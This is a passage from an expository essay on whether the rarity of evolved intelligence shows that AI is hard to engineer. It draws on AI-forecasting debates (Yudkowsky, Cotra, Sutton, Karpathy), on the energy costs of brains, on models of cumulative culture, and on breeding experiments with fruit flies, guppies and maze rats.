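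Another answer is that people value things that do not increase the number of surviving offspring. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of mathematical ability. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, so a gift for calculus would have done little to help them reproduce. Engineers can aim directly for a machine that is good at calculus. Bostrom and Sandberg compare such engineers to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but can turn a BMW into a crude rain collector.

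The remaining answer is that evolution could not produce the design, or has not had time to. DNA codes for proteins, which work in water and exert fairly weak chemical forces. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore think it unlikely that evolution could have produced fast silicon chips, even if an animal would have benefited from having them in its brain. They also count local optima and slowness among evolution's limits. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population, or about 230,000 years, which is most of the time our species has existed.

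These answers explain why humans aren't cleverer, but not all of them explain why other animals never caught up with us. The lack of silicon can't be the reason crows have no technology, because humans developed technology with brains made of neurons. Bostrom and Sandberg make the general point that evolution's inability to use one method doesn't explain why an effect is missing if evolution could have achieved it another way. The drawbacks of a big brain are a better candidate, since they applied to every lineage.

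Their argument also concerns changes to a brain that already exists. They note that it is much harder to build a car from scratch than to fit new wheels to one, and building an AI is more like building the car. They warn that evolution has often done with primitive means what people cannot do with the latest technology. If none of the three answers fits a proposed enhancement, they see strong reason to expect the enhancement to fail or backfire. They therefore treat evolution's record as evidence whose value depends on why evolution did not make the improvement.

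### What one path costs and what another needs

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where he argues with imaginary versions of people who used biology to forecast when AI would arrive. One of them, Moravec, based his forecast on the brain's computing power. Another, an unnamed person on the internet in about 2006, added up the operations performed by all the brains that lived before modern humans and got roughly 10^43. Yudkowsky objects to both that "the resource gets consumed differently".

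Yudkowsky illustrates this with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We see that this is absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks that if we understood how brains and future AIs use computation, comparing their operations would look just as silly.

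In his account, when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first on a graph. The computing power needed falls as knowledge grows, but we cannot infer how fast from the amount evolution used.

Yudkowsky is confident that engineers could eventually build a human-level mind that uses less computation than the brain does. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once to get anything done quickly. A chip can perform billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing its tasks in turn, but the reverse is often impossible because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

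The imaginary Moravec replies that evolution is blind and stupid, so once people have as much computation as evolution needed, they should be able to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky answers that, by this logic, the supercomputers of the day should have come closer to matching the agility and vision of spiders. The spider is a good counterexample to the idea that people can build a brain once they have the computing power to run one. It is weaker against an estimate that also includes the computation needed to find the design.

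Such an estimate could still serve as an upper bound on the computation needed to engineer intelligence. If people can use computation at least as efficiently as evolution did, and evolution was not unusually lucky, they need no more of it than evolution used and might need much less. The bound may be too high to be of practical use. A computer that performed a billion billion operations a second would need about 3 × 10^17 years to complete 10^43 operations.

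Yudkowsky considered this reply when discussing a different forecast, written by Ajeya Cotra in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the cost of training a neural network on the scale of the brain. Yudkowsky objected that this gives an upper bound only if the training would work, and he suspected that the design behind GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would stop improving not far beyond that level. His imaginary opponents answered that if the estimate was bound to be too high, as he also said, then it was an upper bound after all. He conceded that there was "some justice" in this. He maintained that the method gives very little information about when AI will arrive, and he thought, for other reasons, that the resulting dates were too late.

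His objection about unproven designs does not apply to evolution, because evolution did produce intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives 2052 as the central date in Cotra's forecast for transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's later *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the assumptions that critics challenged have held up, including that models would keep improving with scale, but a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Yudkowsky therefore appears to have been right that the date was too late, but too pessimistic himself about scaling.

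### Ghosts and squirrels

Whether evolution's path matters to engineers also depends on what they are trying to build. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. He thinks engineers should study what humans have in common with other animals. He told Dwarkesh Patel in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and he called language "a small veneer on the surface".

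Sutton's reason is that a squirrel learns by acting and seeing what happens, without being shown the right answers. Language models learn from what people have written, so in his view they copy beings who understand the world instead of learning about it themselves. Patel objected that no squirrel has gone to the moon. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, in which no one could work out alone how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted the account but still considered imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning.

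If Sutton is right, complex animal cognition is most of the problem, and technological intelligence is a small further step. That would help the optimists, since several lineages have evolved such cognition. But Sutton was talking about what we need to understand, and did not argue from how often or how quickly anything had evolved.

A few weeks later, in his interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel suggested that squirrel-like intelligence appeared right after the Cambrian explosion, when most of the major animal groups emerged, and that the underlying algorithm might therefore be quite simple. The chronology is wrong if he meant squirrels or anything close to them, because the first mammals appeared roughly 300 million years later, which left plenty of time for difficult changes.

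Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, doubts that animals are a good model for AI. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) responded to Sutton that today's researchers are "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals. By ghosts he meant imperfect copies of humanity, made by training a neural network to imitate an enormous number of human-written documents.

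Karpathy's main example is a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not have learned this by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for a reward, so evolution must have built much of the ability into its brain. A squirrel's abilities therefore do not prove that an algorithm can learn everything from scratch. Engineers cannot practically rerun evolution, so they need another way to avoid starting with a blank slate. They use pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and Karpathy calls it "our crappy evolution".

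Patel questioned the comparison when he spoke to Karpathy. He argued that DNA cannot specify every connection in the brain, because the human genome has about three billion letters and the brain has something like 100 trillion synapses. Evolution must therefore have produced mainly a way of learning rather than a store of knowledge, whereas pre-training supplies a great deal of knowledge. Karpathy agreed that DNA contains learning algorithms in a very compressed form. But he said that during pre-training a model both picks up facts and develops general procedures for solving problems, and he considers those procedures the valuable part.

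In *The space of minds*, Karpathy describes animal intelligence as a single point in a large space of possible minds. Animals evolved in a dangerous world where failing at almost any task could kill them, which favoured broad competence. Developers train language models to imitate text, then to solve particular kinds of problem, and increasingly to please their users. Models aren't eliminated for failing at a single task, such as counting the letters in a word, so their abilities can be very uneven.

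The evidence from 2025 favours Karpathy on the order in which engineers can build things. As Patel pointed out to Sutton, AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although they lacked the lifelong learning that all mammals seem to have. Engineers evidently did not have to reproduce a squirrel's intelligence first. This does not refute Sutton's claim about understanding intelligence, and he could reply that the models' mathematics came from human writing. He does not dismiss the models entirely. Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports his view that they represent about a quarter of intelligence.

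Karpathy's own reasoning shows how intelligence could be hard to evolve without being as hard to engineer. He told Patel that he was surprised intelligence had evolved at all, and would have expected most planets like Earth to have at best "animal-like life forms doing animal-like things". Yet he expected AI agents that could work like an employee or intern within about a decade. He based this forecast on about 15 years of watching problems in AI get solved and predictions about them succeed or fail, not on evolution.

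### Possible, but how hard?

Advocates of the third view still use evolution to show that AI can be built. Yudkowsky writes that "the problem must be solvable in principle because human brains solve it". This is consistent with his other claims, because human brains show that intelligence is possible even if evolution produced them by accident. How hard it is to engineer depends on the engineers' knowledge, tools and approach.

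But the third view is too strong if it means that engineers can learn nothing from evolution beyond this. Unless evolution was lucky, its success also sets an upper bound on how hard intelligence is to engineer. Yudkowsky's belief that evolution used more computation than engineers need relies on the same kind of comparison.

The two paths may also have more in common than the word "ghosts" suggests. Karpathy himself compared the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to a piece of the brain's cortex, because it can learn patterns in text, sound or video. He found such resemblances surprising, since nobody had set out to copy the brain directly. The analogies are loose, but they are a reason not to assume that what worked for evolution is irrelevant to engineering.

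## Low payoff or hard design: why most lineages stayed as they were

Whether the rarity of intelligence shows that it is hard to engineer depends largely on why other lineages never became as intelligent as humans. If they had little use for greater intelligence, or could not sustain it, their history is hardly evidence that it is difficult to design. If many of them would have benefited from it and selection never produced it, the case for difficulty is stronger. Mayr gave both explanations, little benefit and great difficulty, and we cannot tell which is right from the number of times intelligence evolved.

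Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a belief, shows why. For two competing explanations it takes this form:

*odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if intelligence rarely paid ÷ chance of the evidence if it was hard to design)*

If low payoff and hard design each lead us to expect one origin of intelligence on average, the chance of exactly one is about 37 percent under either explanation. Learning that intelligence evolved once therefore shouldn't change how likely we think each explanation is relative to the other. Someone who thought low payoff three times as likely as hard design should still think so.

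On his blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne called human intelligence an "evolutionary one-off", like feathers or the elephant's trunk, and saw no reason to think it more inevitable than a trunk. Few people would conclude from the trunk's rarity that it is profoundly hard to design. A trunk suits a very large plant-eater with a short neck, and not many animals fit that description. In a comment on the post, Richard Dawkins counted about a dozen independent origins of stings, four each of flight and echolocation, and one of language with nested phrases. But such counts, like Mayr's count of eyes, depend on how widely useful a trait is as well as how easily it evolves, and almost any animal that moves about in daylight can use an eye.

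Coyne also pointed out that no snake has evolved to eat grass in the 125 million years snakes have existed, although grass is plentiful. One could reply that eating grass would not benefit a snake, and a reader suggested that digesting it takes a bulky belly, which is awkward for an animal that slithers. Coyne answered that the claim that life fills every niche becomes a tautology if any unfilled niche can be declared not to exist. The low-payoff explanation for the rarity of intelligence risks the same circularity. Saying that a lineage stayed as it was because intelligence would not have benefited it explains nothing unless someone can estimate the benefit in another way.

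The two explanations lead to different predictions. If intelligence rarely gave a net advantage, animals should have heritable variation that selection could act on whenever the balance of benefits and drawbacks shifted. Brains should shrink when the energy they need becomes harder to get, and large brains should occur mainly in animals whose way of life supplies enough energy for them or makes them unusually useful. If good designs were scarce, some lineages should have stalled even where more intelligence would clearly have been an advantage. Breeding experiments are the most direct test of whether usable variation exists, and biologists test the other predictions by comparing species.

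### What a large brain costs

Brain tissue uses about 11.2 watts per kilogram, more than 22 times as much as muscle, according to *Brains and guts in human evolution*. If a chimpanzee's brain tripled to about human size, from 400 to 1,200 grams, the extra tissue would need about 185 kilocalories a day at that rate. That is about 15 percent of the 1,250 kilocalories that a 50-kilogram chimpanzee uses at rest, by a calculation in Isler and van Schaik's *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*. The animal could not save energy by thinking less, because the brain's consumption hardly varies with activity, and starvation can damage the brain permanently. It would therefore have to find the extra food even in the worst weeks of the year.

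Most mammals spend 3 to 4 percent of their resting energy on the brain, and monkeys and apes about 8 percent, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Human adults spend far more, a fifth or above. Estimates for children differ. The same review puts the newborn's share at 87 percent, compared with another estimate of 60 percent, and a five-year-old's at 44 percent. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), which relied on brain scans, found that the brain's needs peak in childhood at the equivalent of 66 percent of resting energy, or 43 percent of the child's total daily energy needs. It also found that children's bodies grow more slowly when their brains use more glucose, which suggests that a long childhood is partly a result of the brain's energy needs.

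A young animal also has to feed its brain before the brain is much help. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, call this the bootstrapping problem. A brain works poorly until it has finished growing and the animal has had time to practise. In most mammals the brain is nearly full-sized around weaning, but the animal learns to use tools or extract hidden food only later. Until then it is smaller and less experienced than an adult, and its brain is larger relative to its body. Van Schaik and colleagues argue that young animals could not feed such a brain alone, so large brains could evolve only where parents supplied the energy.

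Larger-brained mammals raise fewer young. Isler and van Schaik found that among mammals with well-developed newborns, usually born singly, the young of larger-brained species grow more slowly. Among mammals with helpless newborns, larger-brained species have smaller litters. Larger-brained mammals live longer, but not long enough to make up for the lost births, so their populations cannot grow as fast. Isler and van Schaik infer that every lineage has a "gray ceiling", a brain size beyond which its populations would breed too slowly to recover from a crash. They tentatively put the ceiling for apes at 600 to 700 cubic centimetres, about half the size of a modern human brain. They suspect that our ancestors got past it because other group members began to help mothers feed their children.

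Researchers disagree about whether large brains endanger species. Klotz cites evidence that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters. Van Schaik and colleagues cite other studies in which larger-brained species had more stable populations and were more likely to survive when people introduced them to new places. Both could be true if large brains help animals survive ordinary trouble but slow a population's recovery from disaster. Even a higher risk of extinction would not stop selection from producing large brains. It would only remove some of the large-brained lineages afterwards.

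### How animals pay for one

*The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis* (Aiello and Wheeler, 1995) gives the best-known account of how humans met the energy demands of a large brain. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and the human gut is small for a primate of our size. Aiello and Wheeler suggested that a richer diet, which needs less digestion, let our ancestors evolve smaller guts and use the saved energy for their brains. In their sample of 18 species of monkeys and apes, those with larger brains tended to have smaller guts.

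Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, compared the organs of a larger sample of 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and found no general trade-off between brain and gut. Potts (2011), in *Big brains explained*, described the typical trade-off in mammals as one between the brain and fat reserves. Isler and van Schaik interpret these as two ways of surviving a lean season. An animal can live off its fat, which is heavy to carry and slows its escape from predators, or it can be clever enough to keep finding food. Humans do both, perhaps because walking on two legs reduced the energy needed to carry fat.

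Isler and van Schaik accept that, despite the failed test, the original idea may still explain how humans differ from the great apes. In Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*, Aiello praised the new data and suggested that smaller guts, more fat and a different way of moving might all have contributed. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014) found in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* that larger brains go with smaller guts and more parental investment among the cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika. Shrinking the gut seems to be one way to free energy for a larger brain, which some lineages have used and most have not.

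Isler and van Schaik's own theory, the expensive-brain hypothesis, is broader. A lineage can evolve a larger brain only if its members find a steady supply of extra energy or use less energy for something else, including growth and reproduction. They reason that nearly any primate, and perhaps nearly any animal, would benefit from being smarter if it took no extra energy. The differences between species should therefore depend mostly on which of them can find or free up that energy.

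They tested this on primates other than humans. Maximum life span, diet and newborn size together accounted for 79 percent of the variation in brain size after they allowed for body size. Group size and help with the young, which figure in many theories of why intelligence evolved, raised the figure only to 82.5 percent. Adding humans raised it to 86 percent, so our species looks like an extreme case of the primate pattern rather than an exception to it. These figures are correlations, however, and they stress that cause and effect are impossible to separate here. Large brains may be worth having because an animal lives long, but they may also help it live longer.

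Birds show a similar pattern. Van Schaik and colleagues describe a study of 1,176 bird species in which those that feed their young for longer had larger brains as adults. Once the researchers accounted for parental feeding, brain size had almost no link to group size or lasting social bonds. We would expect larger brains to go with particular ways of life, as they do here, if most lineages stayed as they were because a larger brain wasn't worth the resources it required.

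### When learning is better than instinct

Even an animal that could support a larger brain may have little worth learning. Dornhaus's bees illustrate why instinct is better where conditions stay the same for many generations, but conditions can also change too fast for learning to help. Sticklebacks that live near the bottom of lakes are good at learning landmarks, while those in open water have no reliable cues to learn from and have not evolved the skill. Learning is useful when the best behaviour differs between generations but stays the same long enough for an animal to work it out and use it.

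The animal also has to live long enough to benefit from learning. Suppose it takes 10 days to learn to feed and gets almost nothing until then, while a rival with a fixed instinct feeds well from the first day, but only on the 80 percent of days when conditions suit the instinct. If both live for 20 days, the learner feeds well for only half its life and does worse than its rival, but if both live for 200 days, it feeds well for 95 percent of its life and does better. If the food changes every 12 days and the learner has to start again each time, it feeds well on only 2 days in 12, and even an instinct that suits conditions one day in five does better.

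Predators can keep brains small. If most animals in a species die early whatever they do, selection is unlikely to favour an organ whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks only late in life. Isler and van Schaik think this explains why ground squirrels and tree squirrels, which differ mainly in how often predators catch them, differ in brain size.

An animal may lack a mental skill because it has another way to handle the problem. Dornhaus gives the example of the reed warbler, a small bird. Cuckoos lay eggs in its nest, and it can tell them from its own even when the difference is extremely subtle, yet it will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own young. This is probably because the warbler throws out so many cuckoo eggs that it seldom meets a cuckoo chick, so selection for recognising the chicks is weak. Recognising a chick looks like the easier task, so it is hard to believe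 that evolution could not have produced that skill.

A changing environment raises the value of learning but can make a brain harder to feed. Isler and van Schaik report that in all the major groups of primates, species whose energy intake varies more through the year have smaller brains. In some birds, however, species in more seasonal environments have larger brains. A changeable climate is therefore a popular but incomplete explanation of human intelligence. In *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture*, Richerson and Boyd discuss the proposal that human cognition evolved in response to the climate swings of the ice ages, which would make it an ordinary adaptation to a particular niche. They found this proposal poorly specified. Many other mammals lived through the same swings without becoming much like us.

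*A model for brain life history evolution* describes a mathematical model in which solitary individuals use skills to get energy from their surroundings, and brains grow to support those skills. Selection favours a large brain when energy intake rises steeply with skill, the surroundings demand great skill, and skills take a lot of energy to maintain but are essential. Under those conditions, the model produced brains and bodies the size of ancient humans', with no social interaction except maternal care. The result suggests that large brains can evolve without an unusual society, but only in a rather demanding niche.

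### Why cumulative culture is rare

Technology depends on more than what one individual can learn in a lifetime. Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* that many animals have culture in a simple sense. Rats, for instance, learn food preferences from other rats, and one review listed 97 such traditions in feeding alone, among animals as different as baboons, sparrows, lizards and fish. But an individual could learn nearly all of these behaviours alone. Traditions that build up over generations until no individual could invent them were well documented only in humans and in birdsong, with chimpanzees as a possible further case.

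Boyd and Richerson explain the difference with an example about stone tools. Suppose an early hominin discovers how to strike sharp flakes from a rock. Its companions spend time near the same rocks, and some of them work out how to do it too. The habit can last for generations this way, but if a talented individual finds a better technique, the technique is lost when its inventor dies, because every newcomer has to work out flaking alone. Improvements accumulate only if others can learn a new action by watching it.

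General cleverness does not seem to bring the ability to learn by observation. Capuchin monkeys use tools in the wild, learn very demanding tasks in captivity and live in groups where they can watch each other all day. Yet Boyd and Richerson cite good laboratory evidence that capuchins do not learn this way. They also caution that researchers tend to accept imitation in animals only after excluding every other explanation, and so may have missed some cases.

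To see when selection would favour the ability, Boyd and Richerson modelled a population in which a skill adds *D* to an animal's fitness. In each generation there is a chance γ that the environment changes and makes the old skill useless. An animal that learns alone acquires the current skill with probability δ, at a cost *C*ᵢ. An imitator watches *n* animals of the previous generation and copies the skill if any of them has it, at a cost *C*ₛ. Otherwise it tries to learn alone. The mental equipment for imitation costs *K* whether or not there is anything to copy. A few imitators can spread through a population of solitary learners if:

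*[1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ] × (1 − γ) × [D(1 − δ) + Cᵢ − Cₛ] > K*

The first term is the chance that at least one of the animals an imitator watches has the skill, and the second is the chance that the skill is still useful. The third is what the imitator gains by copying the skill instead of trying to learn it alone. When nearly all animals learn alone, few have a difficult skill, so the first term is tiny.

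Once imitators are common, they pass the skill on, and it builds up in the population until the environment changes. In the simplest case, where each animal watches only one other, Boyd and Richerson showed that the left-hand side is then larger by a factor of 1 ÷ [γ + (1 − γ)δ]. The table applies their formulas to an environment that changes once in 100 generations on average, and assumes that both kinds of learning reduce fitness equally.

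| Chance of learning the skill alone | Highest cost at which imitation can spread when rare | Highest cost at which it persists once common |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% of the skill's value | 10% of the skill's value |
| 20% | 16% | 76% |
| 2% | 2% | 65% |

For an easy skill the two limits are almost the same, which fits with simple traditions being widespread. For a skill that only one animal in fifty can learn alone, equipment that reduces fitness by 10 percent of the skill's value would be well worth having in a population of imitators but could never start to spread. An imitator that watches ten others is more likely to see at least one with the skill, so it could spread with a reduction of up to about 18 percent.

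In this model the skill never improves, so Boyd and Richerson built a second one in which each generation moves its behaviour a small fraction of the way towards the best possible. If the fraction is 5 percent, imitation can spread when rare only if it reduces fitness by less than about 5 percent of what a perfect adjustment would add. Once imitation is common, the population can spend most of its time near the best behaviour, and imitation persists even if it reduces fitness much more. In both models selection has to cross what they call an "adaptive valley", because the great benefit of imitation appears only after most of the population can imitate.

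Boyd and Richerson think that imitation must have begun as a side effect of something else, because selection cannot favor a trait for its future benefits. In their example, the ability to understand that others have their own beliefs and goals may have evolved because it helped our ancestors predict what their companions would do. Only later did it allow them to understand the purpose of another's actions and copy them.

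The valley is not obviously a barrier for engineers. They can fund a system that learns from others long before it is useful, and people already have a culture for it to learn from. In the model, this means the chance of finding a skilled teacher is close to one from the start. But Boyd and Richerson assumed that animals able to imitate would occasionally appear and worked out only whether they would spread, so their model doesn't show how hard it is to design a system that can imitate.

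### Brains that shrank

If lineages stay as they are because larger brains need too much energy, some should lose brain tissue when that energy becomes harder to supply. The review *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* cites several studies showing that brains have shrunk as well as grown. A recent paper, *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*, found that in two separate groups of rodents, *Peromyscus* and *Otomys*, populations at high elevation had smaller brains than those lower down. This is consistent with a shortage of oxygen and fuel for the brain, and finding the same pattern in two groups makes coincidence less likely.

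According to Dornhaus, closely related species have repeatedly gained or lost particular skills. A skill can even fade within one animal's life when it stops being useful, along with the part of the brain that supports it. The skill can return when conditions change again.

The losses are good evidence that brains use a lot of energy, but weaker evidence that they are easy to design. A lineage may take a very long time to evolve a complicated organ and still lose it quickly. The repeated gains are more informative, because they mean that selection could produce those skills more than once. Biologists also have to be careful when inferring what caused a change. In bats, for example, one study linked smaller brains to larger testes, which also use a lot of energy, but the link disappeared when researchers took into account how the bats foraged.

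### The case that design limits still mattered

There is fairly strong comparative evidence that the energy brains need kept many of them small. But a brain's energy use depends partly on its design. If nerve tissue that used less energy had evolved, more lineages could have supported more of it. Instead, energy use rises faster with size in brains than in whole bodies. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, a mammalian brain 100 times larger uses about 50 times as much energy, while a body 100 times larger uses only about 31 times as much.

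Some lineages also lacked other traits that a large brain requires. The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring* reports that brains work more efficiently when warm, and that the largest brains for a given body size belong to lineages that combine constant warmth with large young. Most fish, amphibians and reptiles have neither constant warmth nor parents that feed them after hatching. A somewhat larger brain alone might not benefit such an animal, but a larger brain together with warm blood and years of parental care might benefit it greatly. The lineage would then be stuck at a local optimum, and whether to call this low payoff or hard design is partly a matter of definition.

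The evidence on the drawbacks of intelligence is also mostly about brain size, which is an imperfect guide to ability. Insects, for example, use tools and plan with only about 100,000 neurons, as Dornhaus notes. Capuchins are the best candidate for a lineage that stalled where more intelligence would have helped. They already have large brains, live socially and use tools, so learning by watching would seem very useful to them. In Boyd and Richerson's model, selection might not favor this ability at first, but nobody has measured its drawbacks for capuchins or how much they would have to copy. Without those measurements, we can't tell whether capuchins stalled because the ability wouldn't have helped enough to outweigh its drawbacks or because it was hard to evolve.

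The human case is just as ambiguous. Dornhaus observes that early humans did not become more numerous as their brains expanded, and may even have gone through population bottlenecks around the same time. This is easier to explain if most of the advantage of a larger brain came later, from accumulated tools and knowledge, than if the advantage was enormous from the beginning. But a population can stay small for many reasons, such as disease or a limited food supply, even while its cleverest members leave the most children.

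## What breeding experiments show about how hard intelligence is to produce

Biologists can test directly whether a species has the genetic variation needed to improve learning by breeding from its best learners. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, considers whether the neural machinery of learning is so complex and finely tuned that mutations very rarely improve it. If so, such breeding should achieve little, but if most species already have the variation they need, learning should improve within a few generations.

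Breeders predict the result of selection with the breeder's equation:

*response = heritability × selection differential*

The selection differential is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and that of the whole population. Heritability, which ranges from zero to one, is the share of the variation in a trait that parents reliably pass on through their genes. The response is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If brains average 400 grams in the population and 420 grams in the chosen parents, and heritability is one half, the offspring's brains will average 410 grams, a response of 10 grams.

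Breeders usually measure these quantities in standard deviations, which describe how much individuals differ. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top quarter of the population averages about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If heritability is one half, breeding only from that quarter raises the mean by about 0.64 standard deviations in one generation. If heritability is zero, even strict selection does not change the mean.

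### Fruit flies bred for learning

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies that could remember which of two fruits had tasted bitter. In each generation they let the flies lay eggs on orange or pineapple, one of which contained bitter quinine, which flies can taste but not smell. Three hours later they offered both fruits without quinine and bred only from the eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter fruit between generations, so a fixed preference for one fruit did not help.

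The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations learned well, while the unselected control populations still did not. With more training the control flies could reach similar scores, so selection had improved an ability the flies already had. The selected flies learned faster and still avoided the formerly bitter fruit three hours later, while the control flies had lost most of their preference within one hour.

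The improvement was also fairly general. Mery, Kawecki and others taught the flies to associate an odour with violent shaking, a task that involves a different behaviour and a different sense. The selected flies again did substantially better, and they remembered the odour better a day later. Another attempt to breed flies directly for avoiding an odour paired with mechanical shock failed. A general lack of variation in fruit flies is unlikely to explain this failure, because the flies selected using fruit had improved at much the same task.

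The better learners had other weaknesses. Kawecki describes a test in which larvae from each population competed for scarce food with a white-eyed strain. Control larvae made up about 80 percent of the survivors when they competed with this strain, and selected larvae about 55 percent. Adults from the selected populations also lived shorter lives than control flies, by 15 percent for females and 10 percent for males. Kawecki thinks the shorter lives may matter little in nature, where flies seldom grow old, but that the weakness of the larvae matters much more.

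The trade-off also works in reverse. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40 percent less well when young. Flies bred to develop on very poor food also became worse learners. Fruit flies therefore fit the low-payoff explanation well. They have the variation needed to evolve better learning, but learning better can make them less likely to survive to adulthood.

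The drawbacks differ between species. *What are the costs of learning?* reports that parasitoid wasps bred to learn quickly lived as long as ordinary wasps and laid as many eggs. But when the breeders stopped selecting for learning, the wasps' learning ability gradually fell back towards its original level, which suggests that fast learning had some small disadvantage the tests had missed.

Selection can also weaken learning when animals need it less. Zimmer (2014) describes an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced male fruit flies into monogamy. Males normally fight off rivals and look for receptive females. After a few dozen generations without this competition, the flies had become worse at learning.

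Other experiments have varied how useful learning is. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, noted that biologists had "few hard facts about how learning evolves". They tested a theory that compares how often the best action stays the same with how reliably experience identifies it. Suppose one fruit is the better place for a fly to lay eggs in 90 percent of generations, but the fly's experience identifies the better fruit only 70 percent of the time. A fly with an inborn preference for the usual fruit will do better than one that learns. If experience is right 95 percent of the time, the learner will do better.

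Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, reports that after 30 generations of selection, environmental change and the reliability of cues together determined whether flies evolved to learn. In a second experiment, after 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever cue, odour or colour, had been the reliable guide. In both experiments, selection adjusted learning to its usefulness fairly quickly, as we would expect if usefulness often determined how well animals learn.

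### Guppies bred for larger brains

The best-known experiment on brain size used guppies descended from fish in a river in Trinidad. A team led by Alexander Kotrschal and Niclas Kolm set up three separate breeding populations of 75 pairs each. Weighing a brain requires removing it, so the researchers let each pair produce at least two broods before killing the parents. According to *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, they adjusted each parent's brain weight for body length, added the two parents' scores, and bred from the offspring of the pairs in the top and bottom quarters. This produced three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones.

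*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that after two generations, fish bred for large brains had brains about 9 percent bigger for their body size than fish bred for small brains. All three populations responded quickly and in the same way, which suggests that the genetic variation was already there. If each population had needed a new mutation, they would probably have diverged at different times. The large-brained and small-brained fish also differed in the activity of a single gene, which fits Bostrom and Sandberg's suggestion that fairly simple genetic mechanisms control brain size.

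The gap then grew more slowly. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a gap of 13.6 percent in the fourth generation and about 12.5 percent in the fifth. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, however, reports 15.4 percent for the fifth, along with 11.9 percent more neurons. The fish may have begun to run out of easily used variation, but the estimates are too few and inconsistent to be sure.

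To test whether the larger brains worked better, the researchers trained female guppies to associate food with a card showing either two or four symbols. They then put up the cards without food and recorded which side each fish swam to first. The large-brained females did better. They also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring, as the expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts, and grew more slowly when young. In a later experiment in artificial streams with a live predator, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no clear difference to males' survival.

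The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test measured learning ability. They suggested that large-brained fish might have been hungrier and so had more practice, or might have paid more attention to what they saw. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that every fish had fed each day and that a separate test of 24 females found no significant difference in how readily they ate, though such a small sample could easily have missed a modest difference. Kotrschal's team also thought it implausible that a brain enlarged as a whole would make a fish rely more on sight.

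Later tests gave mixed results. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) reported that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males. But when members of the same team tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size did not predict how they learned. Selection for brain size had also changed the fishes' temperament. *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014) linked larger brains to a more "proactive" personality, and a bolder fish may do well in some tests without being cleverer.

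The experiment shows clearly that guppies can quickly evolve larger brains, but less clearly that larger brains make them more intelligent. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Leslie Aiello, who co-developed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, said she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies" and would like to see similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

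### Tryon's maze rats

Breeders can easily misjudge what they have selected for. In work published in 1940, the psychologist Robert Tryon ran a varied group of rats through a maze and counted their errors. He mated the best performers with each other and the worst with each other, and repeated this for seven generations. This produced two strains, "maze-bright" and "maze-dull", that differed greatly in how many errors they made.

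But the bright rats were not more intelligent in general. When the psychologist L. V. Searle gave both strains a wider set of tests in the 1940s, the bright rats were more strongly motivated by food and the dull rats were more nervous of the maze's mechanical parts. Searle found no evidence that the strains differed in learning capacity. Tryon had probably bred partly for appetite and calmness, which help a rat run a maze for food.

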